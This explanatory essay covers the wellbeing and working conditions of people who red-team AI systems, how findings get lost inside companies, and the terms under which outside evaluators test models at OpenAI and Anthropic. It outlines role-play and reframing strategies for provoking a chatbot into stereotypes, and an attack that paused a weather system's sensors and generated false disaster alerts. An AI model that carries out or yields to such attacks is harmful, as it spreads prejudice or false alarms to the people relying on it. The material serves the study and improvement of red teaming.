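Pendse and colleagues call testers' work interactional labour because testers, unlike content moderators, have to produce the harmful material themselves. A tester imagines a malicious user, plays that person, works out who could get hurt, documents what the system produced and starts again. To find out whether a model will write racist material, for instance, she may have to adopt the coded language of white supremacists.

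Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in harm affects people differently from watching it. They cite research on US veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after allowing for how much violence they had seen. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

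The text version is the closest of these to a tester's situation. But a stress response during an experiment is very different from lasting illness, and killing in war is only distantly comparable to a tester's work.

Direct evidence of how the work affects testers is scarce and mixed, and it doesn't yet show how common lasting harm is. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which testers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness, and felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. But the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise felt positive about their tasks, perhaps because they could choose their own topics and avoid whatever upset them.

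Pendse and colleagues therefore borrow protections from professions that do something similar.

| Part of the work | Similar profession | What a tester could do | What an employer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | Think of the role as a separate person, and step out of it after each session | Hold group debriefings, and provide separate accounts for attacks |
| Imagining harms | Therapists | See the work as part of a larger effort to keep people safe | Vary each person's assignments |
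| Documenting harms | Conflict photographers | Learn her own signs of strain and limit exposure when they appear | Employ current or former testers to notice distress and direct people to help |

To deal with the repetition, they draw on content moderators, who try to keep an emotional distance at work without becoming numb outside it. The photographers have the most specific method, which is to write down how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and body. A tester who knows that she sleeps badly after certain sessions can stop earlier next time.

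Debriefing is harder for testers than for actors because non-disclosure agreements usually cover the weaknesses testers find. Pendse and colleagues suggest that the agreements may not cover testers' feelings about the work, so testers from different companies could meet to discuss how it affects them. A tester should probably have someone check her agreement before relying on this. Pendse and colleagues also propose a professional body, modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, to bargain for debriefing time and help contract workers get healthcare.

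Several of the proposals ask testers to think differently about their work, for example as "bearing witness" to harm or as healthy mischief. This could help people who blame themselves for being good at the job, but it doesn't reduce how much harmful material they see. Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support to protective equipment, and an employer would normally remove what danger it could before handing that out. The health company could stop assigning suicide conversations once it has enough examples of the same failure, or use software to produce the variations.

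### Twenty people testing for a stereotype about themselves

The strain may be greater when the harmful material is about the tester. Kim and colleagues studied this with students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than people from prestigious universities in the capital. The derogatory word for these regional universities is *jibangdae*.

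The researchers selected 20 of the 117 people who expressed interest. They excluded seven people who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, on a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice produce the stereotype. They completed the same psychological scales immediately before and after.

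| Measure | Change after testing | Size of change (*d*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The last two values follow from the test statistics that Kim and colleagues report. If the changes followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 would mean about 86 per cent of people became more distressed. Five of the 20 reacted so strongly that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One of them described a pounding heart and found herself accepting what the chatbot said about people like her.

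Kim and colleagues conclude that participants' regard for their group fell while their self-esteem remained stable, perhaps because they protected themselves psychologically. The evidence for this contrast is weak. Self-esteem also fell slightly, and with 20 people the 95 per cent confidence interval for its *d* runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, which includes the 0.47 for group regard. A *p*-value of 0.049 is also unconvincing when it is one of six. The evidence that distress rose is much stronger.

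Participants used their own experience to write attacks. One, a private tutor, had heard that local parents usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about him to a friend. Another moved the same basic request from a job interview to a blind date to an online forum. Some noticed when a reply hurt in a familiar way and used that feeling to choose the next question.

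The participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful, including 26 of the 37 that gave the chatbot a prejudiced role and all nine that pushed it to become more aggressive. But the researchers had provided templates for several of these strategies, and no outsiders attempted the same task. The participants believed that outsiders would have asked shallower questions. STAR, which compared insiders with outsiders for race and gender, found no clear advantage for insiders in provoking harm.

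Participants often had mixed feelings about success. One was proud of a "complete attack" but saddened by what it implied about her life. Failure could be comforting, because a chatbot that rejected the stereotype seemed to take the participant's side. But a man whose attempts all failed had the hardest time. He had repeatedly drawn on his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to call him inferior, and he felt ashamed of having tried.

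Most participants nevertheless spoke positively about the session, and 14 wanted more time. They described moving from being passive users to being people who could challenge an AI system and protect others from it. Kim and colleagues call this a gain in agency and empowerment, but their evidence comes from interviews, and they did not measure agency before and after the session. The interviewers had also taught participants at the start that red teaming makes AI safer, which may have encouraged participants to describe it that way.

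The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effect of reading offensive text for 45 minutes. A comparison with people who tested for a stereotype about another group, or who only read the transcripts, would help. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so it isn't known how long the distress lasted. They also excluded the people they thought most at risk, so a company that recruits without screening might see worse reactions.

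### Whether protections work and strain affects judgement

Kim and colleagues gave all participants the same protections. Participants knew what they might read and could stop at any time with full pay. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and the session included a breathing exercise and a debriefing. Nobody later reported sustained distress. But the study didn't compare any protection with another or with none, and it measured distress before the breathing exercise and debriefing, so the figures can't show whether either helped.

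Pendse and colleagues' proposals are also untested on people who test AI systems. The nearest evidence comes from image moderation. Kim and colleagues cite research in which showing images in grey reduced the burden on moderators without harming their judgement, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. This finding is useful for testing image generators, but greying has no obvious equivalent for a conversation that the tester has to read closely and continue.

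None of this research shows that strain worsens people's judgement, although there are plausible ways it could. Moderators often become less sensitive to disturbing material, which might lead a rater to flag less of it, while a rater who is constantly on edge might flag more. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants found the chatbot's statistical arguments hurtful but made themselves rate them as safe, because they didn't want their feelings to decide the rating. That could be good discipline, or the chatbot could have talked them out of a correct judgement. We can't tell which without independent ratings of the same replies.

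The health company could test whether disturbing conversations affect its nurses' judgement by giving half of them a week of disturbing conversations and the other half a week of dull ones of the same length. It would hide conversations with agreed labels among them at the start and end of the week, and compare how each group's hit rate and false alarm rate changed. The dull conversations would control for ordinary tiredness. The company has reason to protect its nurses whatever the result, but if the group given disturbing conversations misses more failures, the strain also harms patients.

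### From a report to a repair

Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to tell a man with a tight chest that he only needs rest. Her report should include the chatbot's version, the whole conversation and how often the failure recurred when she repeated it. Someone then rates its severity by considering how much harm the answer could do and how many users might receive it. The finding also needs an owner with the authority to change the system, who might retrain the chatbot or add a rule for chest symptoms. Another person then retests the chatbot with the original message and new wordings of it. They also ask ordinary questions about sore muscles, to check whether the chatbot now sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

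Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*. All did red teaming or closely related work, and they included testers, engineers, product managers and university researchers. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. Serious problems found that late are expensive to fix, so managers have a motive to play them down. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled his boss hinting that they should let the people defending the system, known as the blue team, win.

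Testing for keywords can miss failures. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. If the health company tested this way, "you have strained a muscle" would pass because it contains no forbidden word. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did no more than it had to because it would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety.

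Another tester described a finding that reached the right people but was not fixed. His team was testing weather prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors connected to the AI system. They also made the system generate false reports of disasters, which the client's leaders at first thought might be entertaining enough for social media. As the implications became clear, the leaders grew angry and ordered the attacks to stop. According to the tester, the defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture. The client therefore needed to assign the finding to someone who could order a redesign, not just to the defenders.

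Known failures can go untested because people assume they have been fixed. One manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid strategies already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those. New attacks are valuable, but someone also has to repeat the old ones, because an old failure can return in a later version of a model.

Most of these stories come from one side of a conflict, and the researchers found some interviewees through other interviewees. The keyword lists may also reflect Chinese regulation more than practice elsewhere. The interviews are good evidence of how findings can get lost, but they don't show how often it happens. In a more encouraging case from the interviews, a team arranged for a counsellor to help when someone testing a therapy chatbot showed signs of distress.

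Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes are cheaper. The health company could also agree on severity levels before testing and have someone outside the product team track each serious finding until it is retested. It should also tell the tester what happened to her report. Pendse and colleagues note that moderators rarely see the effect of their work, and a tester who learns that her chest-pain conversation led to a fix may find it easier to bear having written it.

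### Pay, contracts and silence

The people who report findings often have less power than those who must act on them. *Organization Matters* describes a government project with six junior testers on the red team and seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team made up of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said employees had to look after their own mental health.

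At one company, testing of AI-generated pornography gradually moved from men to women. One of the women said managers had noticed the effect on male colleagues, some of whom had moved to other work or left, and thought women were less likely to quit. This account comes from one workplace, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, but it shows how an employer can respond to a known hazard by changing who is exposed to it.

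Pay affects how easily a person can stop. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and paid in full even if someone left early. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so a worker who took a break after a disturbing conversation lost earning time. Gillespie and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) that volunteers and crowdworkers also depend on whatever support the organiser chooses to provide.

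Many testers work on short contracts and sign non-disclosure agreements. Pendse and colleagues argue that this makes it financially risky for testers to speak about the psychological effects of their work, and difficult to organise for better conditions. Secrecy about a dangerous technique can be justified, since publishing it could help attackers, but a non-disclosure agreement can also keep a tester from warning others that a company ignored her report.

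Public exercises are more open, but participants gain little influence over the product. Singh and colleagues observed three public red-teaming events and found that they teach people how models fail but limit them to evaluating systems that companies have already built. If patients at a public event discovered that the health chatbot misled people who live far from a clinic, they could report it, but they would have had no say in whether it should give diagnoses.

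### Outside evaluators in autumn 2026

A company can also bring in outside evaluators, who should be freer to report bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that independence matters partly because evaluators without a conflict of interest can choose which risks to examine. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the arrangement is largely voluntary. The developer also controls access to unreleased models.

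The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms on which outsiders tested OpenAI's models. They could freely publish the results of independent tests on released models. When they tested a model before release, they worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the results. OpenAI therefore had the most control over publication when a finding could still have affected the release.

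In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Both companies also joined a voluntary White House accord that encouraged outside audits. The table compares the September promises with arrangements that the companies and evaluators had announced by mid-November. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research both evaluate AI models.

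| | Promised | Announced arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Access at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Publication at Anthropic | Key findings "without editorial control" | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
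| Access at OpenAI | Comparable to an employee's | Four evaluators signed agreements on 16 November, with access that depends on what each evaluation needs |
| Publication at OpenAI | "Editorial independence" | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may redact confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

As Anthropic describes it, its arrangement with METR comes close to the promise, though METR hadn't commented when Reuters reported the terms. Anthropic's other partnerships are more limited. It is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

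OpenAI's agreements differ more from what Altman promised. thezvi welcomes them and considers the four evaluators credible, but argues that access decided separately for each evaluation isn't employee-level access. That seems right, because an employee can come across a problem that nobody asked her to look for. The first phase could still develop into something broader. Apollo plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months.

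The final terms are also better than those the companies sought earlier, if Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* is correct. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies have some reason to fear leaks, but a detail that would help a competitor may also be the evidence for a risk.

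The developers still choose their evaluators, and in some cases pay them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Faculty. Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Taking no payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation to see unreleased systems.

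Outside evaluators may also struggle to learn how a company handles its own findings. Researchers learned of the stalled reports described in *Organization Matters* because employees spoke to them in confidence. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee says that managers ignored a warning and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

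Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews, which would be much less useful if employees expected to lose their jobs for answering honestly.
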